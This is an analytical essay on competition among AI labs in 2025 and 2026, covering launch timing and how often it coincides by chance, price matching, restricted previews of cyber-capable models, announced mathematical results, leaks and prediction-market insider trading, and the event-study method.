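Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within the hour, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*. Both companies were selling to programmers. Anthropic's model could take in a million tokens at once and split a job among several agents, while OpenAI advertised its model as about 25% faster and more independent on long tasks. OpenAI also launched Frontier, a platform for companies to manage their AI agents.

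OpenAI could not have prepared a model launch in an hour, so it must have been ready to launch that day, whatever Anthropic did. It could have learned Anthropic's date beforehand or held a finished launch for the right moment, but Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) reports only that the launches coincided and mentions no change of plan.

In April, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). No one reported that the launch date had changed.

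In July, a Chinese lab went first instead. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. Companies considering running K3 themselves therefore saw Anthropic's new model before they could download Moonshot's. The timing suited Anthropic, but no report says that Anthropic chose it for that reason.

On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI again launched models within hours of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, then OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper relatives of GPT-6 Astra (The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*). OpenAI claimed its new models handled tasks substantially better than Anthropic's best. The chiefs of both companies had called for a slowdown in AI development only days earlier.

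The November launches came over ten days, and a leak shows that the last major model was already being tested before the first launch. On 2 November, a week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra with users of its coding tool. It cited one user's bill, on which the unannounced model accounted for 19.8% of usage. OpenAI launched the model fifteen days later.

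The article is a weak source. It also predicted Anthropic models numbered 5.5, but the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It did get the name of OpenAI's model right, and the limits it gave for Anthropic's, a million tokens in and 128,000 out, match those of Fable 5.2. TecAdmin describes OpenAI as having "answered" Anthropic and Google on 17 November. If so, OpenAI responded through the release date or the price, because the model was already finished enough for customers to use.

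### Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft have more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they have been much slower to respond. DeepSeek's R1 was a particular problem for Meta, whose Llama models were also open-weight. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to study R1. It released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, 75 days after R1 came out. That was a Saturday, an unusual day for a launch, and Zuckerberg said it was when Llama 4 was ready.

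The Llama 4 launch went badly. The version that scored well on LMArena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the model people could download. Meta then reorganised instead of rushing out a replacement. In June it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a training-data supplier, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman counts dozens of OpenAI researchers who left for the new division or for Thinking Machines, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief.

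The first result, Muse Spark, came in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Since then Meta has released models at roughly its rivals' pace, with seven this year by the count in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. No reporting suggests that Meta moved any of these dates because of a rival. It responded to the failure of Llama 4 by rebuilding, which took longer than most flagship models last.

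Microsoft began as OpenAI's partner and at first responded to launches by quickly putting OpenAI's models into its own products, as with Bing in 2023 and the free o1 in Copilot in 2025. That left it dependent on a company that was also becoming a competitor. On 28 August 2025, three weeks after GPT-5, Microsoft began public testing of MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it had trained entirely by itself. In October it agreed new terms with OpenAI that allowed it to pursue human-level AI independently. These moves protected Microsoft against its dependence on OpenAI and had little to do with answering GPT-5. Microsoft sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it does not need to match either company's launch dates.

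### How often dates would match by chance

Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people will bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. That is a good bet, but both companies release so often that it would be nearly as good if they ignored each other.

Amar Ujala counts 14 OpenAI models and 12 Anthropic models in 2026 up to 18 November, a period with 230 weekdays. If each model had its own launch day and each company picked its weekdays at random, each of OpenAI's 14 days would have a 12 in 230 chance of also being one of Anthropic's. The expected number of shared days would be 14 × 12 / 230, or 0.73.

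The number of chance matches roughly follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. With an average of 0.73, the probability of no match is e^−0.73, or 48%, and the probability of exactly one is 0.73 × e^−0.73, or 35%. The probability of two or more is therefore about 17%. There were two matches, on 5 February and 22 September.

The models did not each have their own day, though. OpenAI's 14 models came out on about ten days, if the three versions of GPT-5.6 count as one launch:

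| Month (2026) | OpenAI models | Launch days |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 |
| March | GPT-5.4 Thinking; GPT-5.4 mini | 2 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 1 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 1 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 |
| October to November | GPT-6.1 Terra; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 2 |

Anthropic launched Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, and Fable 5.2 together with Mythos 5.2. If Amar Ujala's count of 12 includes all four models, Anthropic also had ten launch days. The expected number of shared days then falls to 10 × 10 / 230, or 0.43, and the probability of two or more shared days to 7%. If the count excludes the Mythos models, Anthropic had up to 12 launch days and the probability is about 10%.

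Two shared days therefore look somewhat unlikely to be pure chance, but less so given that labs prefer to launch midweek. If both launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, there would be 138 possible days instead of 230, and the probability of two or more matches would rise to 16%. The true figure lies between the two estimates, since Anthropic released Opus 5 on a Friday and Fable 5.2 on a Monday.

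Adding Google's 11 models and Meta's 7 brings the comparison to four companies, or six pairs. The same calculation for all six pairs gives an expected total of about three shared launch days. That is an upper limit because it counts every model as a separate launch. Still, anyone looking for a striking coincidence among the big labs should expect to find one every year.

The two launches on 5 February were less than an hour apart, which is more striking than their falling on the same day. If each company launched at a random time in an eight-hour working day, two launches on the same day would be less than an hour apart about 23% of the time. The expected number of pairs of launches within an hour of each other in the year is then 0.43 × 0.23, or 0.1. But both companies are in San Francisco and tend to launch in the morning, so the real figure is higher.

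Launches a week apart are hardly evidence that one lab is responding to the other. At this year's pace, about two of Anthropic's ten launches should come a week or less before an OpenAI launch by chance. Chance is enough to explain the timing of GPT-5.5 in April.

Reports that a lab changed its launch date are much stronger evidence of a response to a rival than launch dates alone. They show what the lab would have done without the rival and which company was responding, while a shared date could mean that either company was responding to the other. For example, Altman had promised o3-mini before DeepSeek's release, so its launch eleven days afterward was not the quick answer it appeared to be.

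Such reports have weaknesses, since they usually rely on anonymous staff and reporters have more reason to pursue a story about panic than one about a schedule that held. Labs also move dates for routine reasons. Sun mentions development problems and server capacity alongside rivals' announcements as common causes of date changes at OpenAI. The reports about ChatGPT and GPT-5.2 are convincing because they link the change of date to a particular rival and, in the case of GPT-5.2, because The Verge published the new date before the launch.

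### The kinds of response

Sorted by what the responding lab did, the cases look like this:

| Response | Case | Time after the rival's move | Evidence that it was a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier date | ChatGPT, after word of Anthropic's chatbot | 2 weeks | Strong |
| Earlier date | GPT-5.2, after Gemini 3 | 23 days | Strong, though OpenAI denies it |
| Launch on the same day or the day before | GPT-4o, before Google I/O | 1 day ahead | Fairly strong |
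| Launch on the same day or the day before | GPT-5.3-Codex, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Under an hour | Weak |
| Launch on the same day or the day before | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, with Claude Opus 5.5 | Hours | Weak |
| Launch soon after | Claude Opus 5, after Kimi K3 | 8 days | Weak |
| Price cut or free access | o3-mini and o1, after DeepSeek R1 | Up to 11 days | Moderate for the terms, none for the date |
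| Price cut or free access | GPT-6.2 Astra, after Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 days | Moderate for the price, weak for the date |
| Change of priorities | Google, after ChatGPT | Weeks | Strong |
| Change of priorities | OpenAI, after Gemini 3 | 13 days | Strong |
| Open-weight release | OpenAI's gpt-oss, after DeepSeek R1 | 197 days | Moderate |

Changes in priority are the best-documented response because they involve memos and many employees, and they can last for years. After ChatGPT, Google merged its AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis in 2023, and co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work full-time. These changes matter more than any single launch date. Google took almost three years to get from the first code red to the model that prompted OpenAI's own code red.

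#### Price cuts

Labs can change prices more easily than models, and they have changed prices often this year. OpenAI set GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the promotional prices of the matching GPT-5.6 models, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*. On the same day, Anthropic said Opus 5.5 would cost 40% less to run on typical work than Opus 5.

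Since then, the companies have repeatedly landed on identical prices:

| Price per million tokens, input / output | First model at this price | Later model at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| $4 / $20 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, from 1 December |
| $2 / $10 | GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October, and Carbon, 10 November, as introductory prices |
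| $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Claude Haiku 5.5, for prompts under 100,000 tokens |

These four matches in about ten weeks suggest that the labs look at one another's price lists, though any one of them could be a coincidence, since the American labs favour round numbers and usually charge five times as much for output as for input. The match between GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 is the strongest evidence, because when OpenAI published Luna's price, Anthropic had said only that Haiku would follow in the coming weeks.

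OpenAI attributes its cuts to improvements in how it runs its models, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is its most efficient model, and each says it is passing the savings on. Even if this is true, the cuts could still be a response to competition, which determines whether a lab passes on its savings or keeps them as profit. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, says the two companies are in a price war that is reducing their ability to profit from AI.

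Kharazian separates price cuts on the most expensive models from launches of cheaper models, which save customers far more. A company that uses 10 billion input tokens and 2 billion output tokens a month would have paid $200,000 for GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The November cut lowers that bill to $160,000, while moving the same work to GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10, lowers it to $40,000.

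Chinese competitors are another reason for the price cuts, along with rivals in San Francisco. Mint reported in October that cheap Chinese models had been taking work from the American labs, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max undercuts even GPT-6.2 Sol. A price cut may therefore be a response to several companies at once, which makes it harder to link to one launch than a changed release date is.

#### Open-weight releases

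American labs seldom answer a rival by releasing an open-weight model. The clearest case is OpenAI's. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. In August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman's public change of mind makes it plausible that DeepSeek influenced the release, but the models came 197 days after R1, and OpenAI kept its stronger models closed.

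Meta, by contrast, switched to closed models after Llama 4. Every model that TecAdmin lists for November is also closed. Unlike a price cut, which a lab can reverse in a day, an open-weight release is permanent.

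## What the public learns before a model can be used

A lab can respond to a rival by previewing a model before customers can use it. OpenAI previewed its video model Sora in February 2024, on the same day Google announced Gemini 1.5, but customers couldn't use Sora for almost ten months. Software companies were announcing products early long before AI labs existed, and economists understand fairly well when doing so benefits a company.

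### Why firms announce early

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, study goods, such as computer systems, that are more useful to each buyer when many other people own compatible ones. When a better but incompatible system appears, the first people to adopt it have hardly anyone to exchange files with, and they bear most of the burden of the change. The market can therefore stay with the old system too long. It can also switch too quickly, because newcomers who choose the new system ignore the people they leave stranded on the old one.

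When buyers hear that a better system is coming, some of them wait for it instead of buying the old one and adding to its lead. The new system then starts out with customers waiting for it, which can be enough to win a market it would otherwise have lost.

Chatbots fit this only loosely, since a Claude user gains little from other people using Claude. The cost of moving between suppliers matters more. Suppose a company wants a coding agent for the next twelve months. A rival's agent is on sale today and is worth $10,000 a month to the company. The announced agent will be worth $13,000 a month, the company's existing tool is worth $6,000, and moving from one agent to another costs $12,000. If the announced agent is *w* months away, the choices are worth, in thousands of dollars:

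- sign with the rival and stay: 120
- sign with the rival and switch later: 144 − 3*w*
- keep the existing tool and wait: 156 − 7*w*

The company waits if the new agent is less than three months away. Between three and eight months, it signs with the rival and switches later. Beyond eight months, it signs with the rival and stays. If switching costs only $2,000, the company waits no more than two weeks. Announcements should therefore matter little on OpenRouter, where switching is easy, and more to companies that have built their work around one agent.

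The promise also has to be credible. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, studied "vaporware", software that its maker announces long before it arrives, if it ever does. Of 123 important products that firms announced before introducing them between 1985 and 1995, 47% were more than three months late. They argue that some firms announced vaporware on purpose to discourage competitors. This can work for a while, but customers learn to discount the dates of a firm that keeps missing them.

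A firm can sometimes benefit from keeping a product secret. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that faces a possible competitor. The firm keeps quiet about a product it is developing if it is good at forecasting the market and early news would do little to raise demand. If early news would raise demand a lot, it announces its plans truthfully. AI labs already know that demand exists, so an announcement gives rivals other information, such as the score they have to beat or a feature they can copy.

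Another problem with early announcements has traditionally been that customers stop buying the current product. This matters less for AI labs, because a ChatGPT subscriber usually gets the new model for the same monthly fee. A bigger problem for the labs is missing the release date they announced.

Google was counting on Gemini 3.5 Pro to catch up in coding. At its I/O conference on 19 May 2026, Pichai asked the audience to "Give us until next month to get it to you", and he repeated the June date on an investor call on 3 June. Google did not release the model in June. On 16 July, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Google was months behind schedule and that the delay worried some of its own engineers and managers. According to Sophia and Singh in *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*, investors connected the delay to doubts about Google's spending on data centres.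 On 22 July, Pichai spent part of an earnings call defending the company's AI strategy (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*).

A shareholder sued on 2 October. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026), accuses Google's parent company, Pichai and the finance chief of hiding "disappointing training results" that made a long delay likely. No court has tested the claim. Bad training results in May would be serious, but an honest forecast can also turn out wrong, and the complaint relies on a news report to explain how the problem came to light. Google could have avoided missing a date by saying only that a stronger model was in development.

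### How long customers wait

| Model | Announcement | Who could use it meanwhile | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | Safety testers and some artists | 9 December 2024 | 298 days |
| OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024 | Safety researchers who applied | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April 2026 | Selected partners | None, but its successor Fable 5 was out by mid-July | Up to about 100 days |
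| Gemini 3.5 Pro | 19 May 2026 | — | Promised for June, still missing on 22 July | Over 64 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Testers, then Daybreak Access organisations | The week after 3 September | About 5 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | 10 November 2026 | 13 days |

These well-known waits are not typical, since many of this year's models went on sale the day their makers announced them. The reasons for waiting have also changed. OpenAI showed Sora and o3 early mostly because they were impressive, while the labs say they staged the three releases of 2026 because of the models' hacking ability.

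Previewing Sora did not secure the market for OpenAI. By the time customers could use it, Runway, Luma and the Chinese company Kuaishou all had video generators open to the public. Based on the coding-agent example, this is roughly what we would expect when customers face a long wait and can switch easily.

The model people eventually get may also differ from the one they heard about, as happened with o3. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3, a reasoning model, had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested the December version on visual puzzles, confirmed that the released model was different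 and had been tuned for use in products.

OpenAI also changed its plans for o3 twice. In February 2025, Altman said it would not come out separately and would become part of GPT-5. In April he reversed this, and o3 went on sale two weeks later. Anyone who had put off a purchase in December because of the preview could not have known whether o3 would be released separately, or when.

### Limited access as protection and as marketing

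Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in from start to finish.

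*The Oracle's Gambit* calculates the value of such a head start. In its model, an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to break in. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. In each one-week round, a step succeeds with probability κ, which depends on the AI model in use, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker has a 31% chance of finding the flaw each week and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit, so the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, on average.

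The same sum for both sides, using the paper's estimates and one week for shipping the patch, gives these average times for a single flaw:

| AI model in use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the exploit is ready three weeks before the patch ships. If only the defender has it and the attacker uses Opus 4.6, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't help, because both sides then use Opus 4.6 and the exploit is still ready first.

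The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to having fewer steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because by the paper's own estimates a defender with GPT-4o would usually have shipped a patch first. Later models improved more at building exploits than at writing and testing patches, which matters at least as much as the number of steps.

The paper recommends a head start of 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two. When the researchers randomly varied their capability estimates, some head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases. The exact length is less reliable because it depends on what each week of delay costs the lab. Nobody outside a lab knows that cost, so the researchers chose a value for which the best head start is neither zero nor the whole period.

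Other assumptions matter more for a race. The paper assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes, which fails if somebody steals the new AI model. It also assumes that defenders can see exactly how far the attackers have got, which overstates the defenders' strength. It leaves competition between labs to future work, so its lab never has to worry about a rival's launch. In the paper, the public gets the whole model when the window closes, whereas Anthropic sells the public only the more limited Fable.

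Google's head start for defenders looks very short compared with that advice. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports that Google first released Carbon to defenders in its Fairwind Program while it continued to test safeguards. If Carbon is about as good as Mythos Preview, a defender would need about ten weeks to find, patch and test an average flaw, so the 13 days before general release cover less than a fifth of the time needed.

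Limited access also has commercial uses. A small group of partners needs few chips, and the lab can watch them closely enough to make distillation difficult. The partners are often large companies that the lab would like as permanent customers. The restriction also generates publicity, since a lab that calls a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very good. Mozilla's 271 repairs benefited Firefox users and were also good advertising for Anthropic.

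Outsiders can't easily separate the security motive from the commercial one, but the timing of the window's end is some evidence. A lab that cared only about security would keep the window open until defenders had finished patching, while one that cared only about sales would close it when a rival launched. Google released Carbon to everybody one day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, but this is only weak evidence of a commercial motive because the date may have been fixed earlier. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models restricted through several rival launches, which fits the security motive better, although it earns money from the same technology through Fable in the meantime.

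### Results from models nobody can use

Labs also announce what an internal model has done without releasing the model. The best-known early case is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard. Google DeepMind announced the same for a version of Gemini on Monday 21 July. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points.

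OpenAI was first by two days, but Google had better evidence. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers at the company's request, while the contest's coordinators graded Google's. Hassabis said Google had waited because the organisers had asked labs to let experts check the results and let the students celebrate first. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it did.

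Neither announcement came with a product. Altman said OpenAI would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. On 1 August, Google gave a small group of mathematicians the gold-medal version of its model and gave its highest-paying subscribers a faster version, which performed at bronze level in Google's own testing.

The mathematics has since become much harder. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The same month, it published a faster method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that most scientific computing relies on, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result. On 24 November, it added a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that, for very large matrices, doubling the size multiplies the work by 2^2.25,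 or about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Unlike the o3 scores, a proof is something outsiders can check without access to the model. OpenAI's main topology result comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The public can be sure that the model, or the people working with it, found a correct proof. But a proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempt cost, or how well the model would do on a customer's work. Because labs choose which results to publish, famous successes are a poor guide to average performance.

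On 30 November, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had produced four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the American standards, but expects the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them.

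Publishing the attack gave defenders and attackers the same information at the same time, which *The Oracle's Gambit* advises against for a hacking model. The case for publishing is stronger here because the attack needs a powerful quantum computer. An attacker without one cannot use the paper, so defenders have time to respond. Publication also let cryptographers outside Anthropic judge how serious the result was.

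#### The mathematicians' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a statement against this kind of announcement. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians care about those problems because working on them has tended to produce new ideas, and a solution is only a proxy for the understanding they want. A company that needs a headline can solve a problem and leave others to develop that understanding.

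OpenAI released its hundreds of results 25 days after the statement and has continued to release more since. It has also made the work easier to check by providing formal proofs of its biggest claims. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) describes a further dispute about credit, in which thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration reserving authorship for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

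The disagreement is about whether understanding follows once a correct proof exists. Matrix multiplication gives the labs some support, since outsiders took up OpenAI's method and found their own proof of it within weeks. But this took experts' time, on a problem and schedule they did not choose. Younger mathematicians have more at stake. In a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, about 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release.

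Solving a famous math problem gives a lab a nearly ideal announcement. Reporters can explain why the problem matters, rivals can't argue that the test was unfair, and the lab reveals very little about its next product. As long as that is true, appeals to the values of mathematics are unlikely to change the labs' behavior much.

### How secrets get out

Most of what the public learns early comes from people the lab did not authorise to speak. Many people know about a launch beforehand because staff use the model for weeks, outside companies test it, and cloud providers prepare to host it. The public knew OpenAI's code names Garlic and Spud, and learned of GPT-6.2 Astra from a customer's bill 15 days before its launch. Labs also reveal some information themselves by testing unnamed models on Arena, where users try to guess who made them.

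Reporters' sources tend to be right about release dates but unreliable about what the model is, as with the conflicting accounts of Garlic. Bad news also leaks, as when Bloomberg reported the length of Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay before Google had told investors.

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the engineer allegedly wanted to record confidential talks about OpenAI's technology. The engineer has not been convicted. Most leaks happen very differently, when somebody talks to a journalist.

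### Betting on release dates

Prediction markets let people earn money from secrets without talking to anybody. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known sites, offer contracts on when a lab will release its next model. An employee who knows the date can buy the right contract, and the price then moves to reflect that knowledge. The sites have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets improve the forecast, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, but those people's employers disagree.

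*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) uses one of these markets to judge how early news gets out. A Polymarket contract on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. The rise doesn't show that an insider was trading, because Altman posted a screenshot of ChatGPT 5 that day and The Verge had reported in July that the model would arrive in August. Traders were still uncertain about the date less than a week before one of the industry's most anticipated launches.

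The bets on GPT-5.2 look more suspicious. The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet during the preceding week that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI launched it on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total. But on 5 December The Verge had reported an expected launch date of 9 December, so anyone who read and trusted that report could have made the same bet. To tell whether the accounts had inside information, one would need to know whether each of them bet before The Verge's article appeared.

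The broadest evidence comes from Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see what an account (a "wallet") bought but not who owns it. Unusual Whales searched for bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, based on account age, trading history and bet size. Some of the flagged bets were on the release dates of Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's browser. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of Wired's account of the analysis.

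The strongest evidence comes from the 40 hours before the browser's launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of nearly $24,000 each. New users rarely begin with bets that large, and so many appearing at once suggests one person with several wallets, or a group sharing a tip. The pattern doesn't show who the source was, and it could have been an employee, a contractor, a journalist or a friend of one. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, points out that unusually successful trading doesn't establish who traded or what they knew. Because the ledger is public, other people can also copy a promising wallet's bets, which can make a single leak look like many.

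The total of 77 is harder to interpret because it has no denominator. If Unusual Whales started from winning bets and looked for odd features, some of the 77 will be people who guessed right. A better test would also apply the same criteria to losing bets. If new accounts with large stakes won no more often than the prices implied, the pattern would mean little.

OpenAI's own investigation is the firmest evidence that insiders do this. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, in Simo's words to staff, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades. The dismissal shows that OpenAI judged at least one employee to have broken its rules, but it doesn't connect that employee to the GPT-5.2 accounts, the browser wallets or any other release date.

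#### The Google case and the law

The first criminal case against an AI lab's employee concerned search data. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he used the account name AlphaRaccoon to bet about $2.75 million on Google's "Year in Search" results before Google published them, and made about $1.2 million. He placed the bets between October and December 2025. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, filed a civil complaint the same day as the criminal charges, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

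Google told Axios that the employee had found the information with a tool open to all staff, and that it had placed the employee on leave (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). A company will struggle to find out who has bet on a secret if thousands of people can look it up.

The criminal case may be connected to model launches. In December 2025, BeInCrypto reported that a wallet other traders suspected belonged to a Google insider had earlier won over $150,000 betting on the date of a Gemini 3.0 release. The wallet appears to be the one in the case, but prosecutors mentioned no bet on a model in their announcement, and BeInCrypto describes the allegation as speculation.

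Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges on 2 September. His defence is essentially that he was gambling, according to the title of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). This matters because the commodities charge depends on the Polymarket contracts falling under federal derivatives law. On 9 October, the CFTC proposed a rule that would expressly define event contracts as swaps, a kind of derivative it regulates, but exclude casino-style gambling, according to Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026). The agency took comments until 18 November.

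Companies are extending their insider-trading policies to cover prediction markets. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* lists product-release dates among the information that could expose an employee to prosecution for betting on it. These policies should reduce betting by employees who are worried about their jobs, but they will do less to stop friends and contractors. Fewer insider bets would make market prices slightly less accurate as forecasts.

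### What is still a surprise on launch day

People are now almost never surprised that a new flagship model exists. Labs number their models in order and replace them every couple of months, so people expect a successor even before its name leaks. The surprises come from internal models, whose results a lab can keep secret until the papers are ready. Many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, so the answer of 9/4 was a surprise in addition to the news that a model could find it.

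Release dates are hard to predict months ahead but fairly easy in the last week. FutureSearch's estimate for the Gemini 4 flagship was seven months too late, while The Verge's date for GPT-5.2 was off by two days. Good reporting can raise the chance of an OpenAI launch from roughly 12% in an ordinary week to near certainty, but usually only a few days beforehand. Some of this news may also reach financial markets, since Björkegren finds suggestive movement in bond yields in the seven business days before a release.

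Most of the remaining surprise is about quality. Testers' impressions get out, but they are vague and come disproportionately from excited people. Talk before Gemini 3's release was so enthusiastic that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, joked that he had heard the model "answers questions before you ask them". Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* warned that such excitement can lead to disappointment, as it had for some users of GPT-5. Months of news about how much better GPT-5 would be had left people expecting more than they got.

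Even on launch day, the public mostly has the lab's own scores, on tests the lab selected. Independent results arrive over the following days and weeks. For o3, the independent scores were less than half of those OpenAI had reported four months earlier. The public can therefore know about a model well before its launch and still not know how good it is when it is released.

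## What stock and bond prices do around a release

Independent tests of a new model take days or weeks to appear, but investors trade on the news immediately. Share and bond prices are therefore an early measure of how investors judge a launch. Economists have studied dozens of releases this way and found movements in both markets. However, the samples are small, and bonds have moved in the opposite direction from what simple theory predicts.

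### How an event study works

To measure how a release affects prices, economists use a method known as an event study:

1. List the dates of the events, using a rule that ignores what prices did on those dates.
2. Choose a window around each date, such as the 15 trading days before and after it.
3. Measure how far the price moved within the window, and subtract the movement to be expected anyway. If a share normally moves in step with the market and the market fell 2%, a 5% fall in the share counts as 3%.
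4. Average the results over all the events, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out.
5. Repeat the calculation on placebo dates, which are days picked at random, to see how often chance alone produces a movement as large.

Suppose a researcher draws 5,000 sets of placebo dates, and 100 of them, or 2%, give a larger fall than the real dates did. Researchers usually double this figure, because a large rise would have caught their attention too, and report a p-value of 0.04. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

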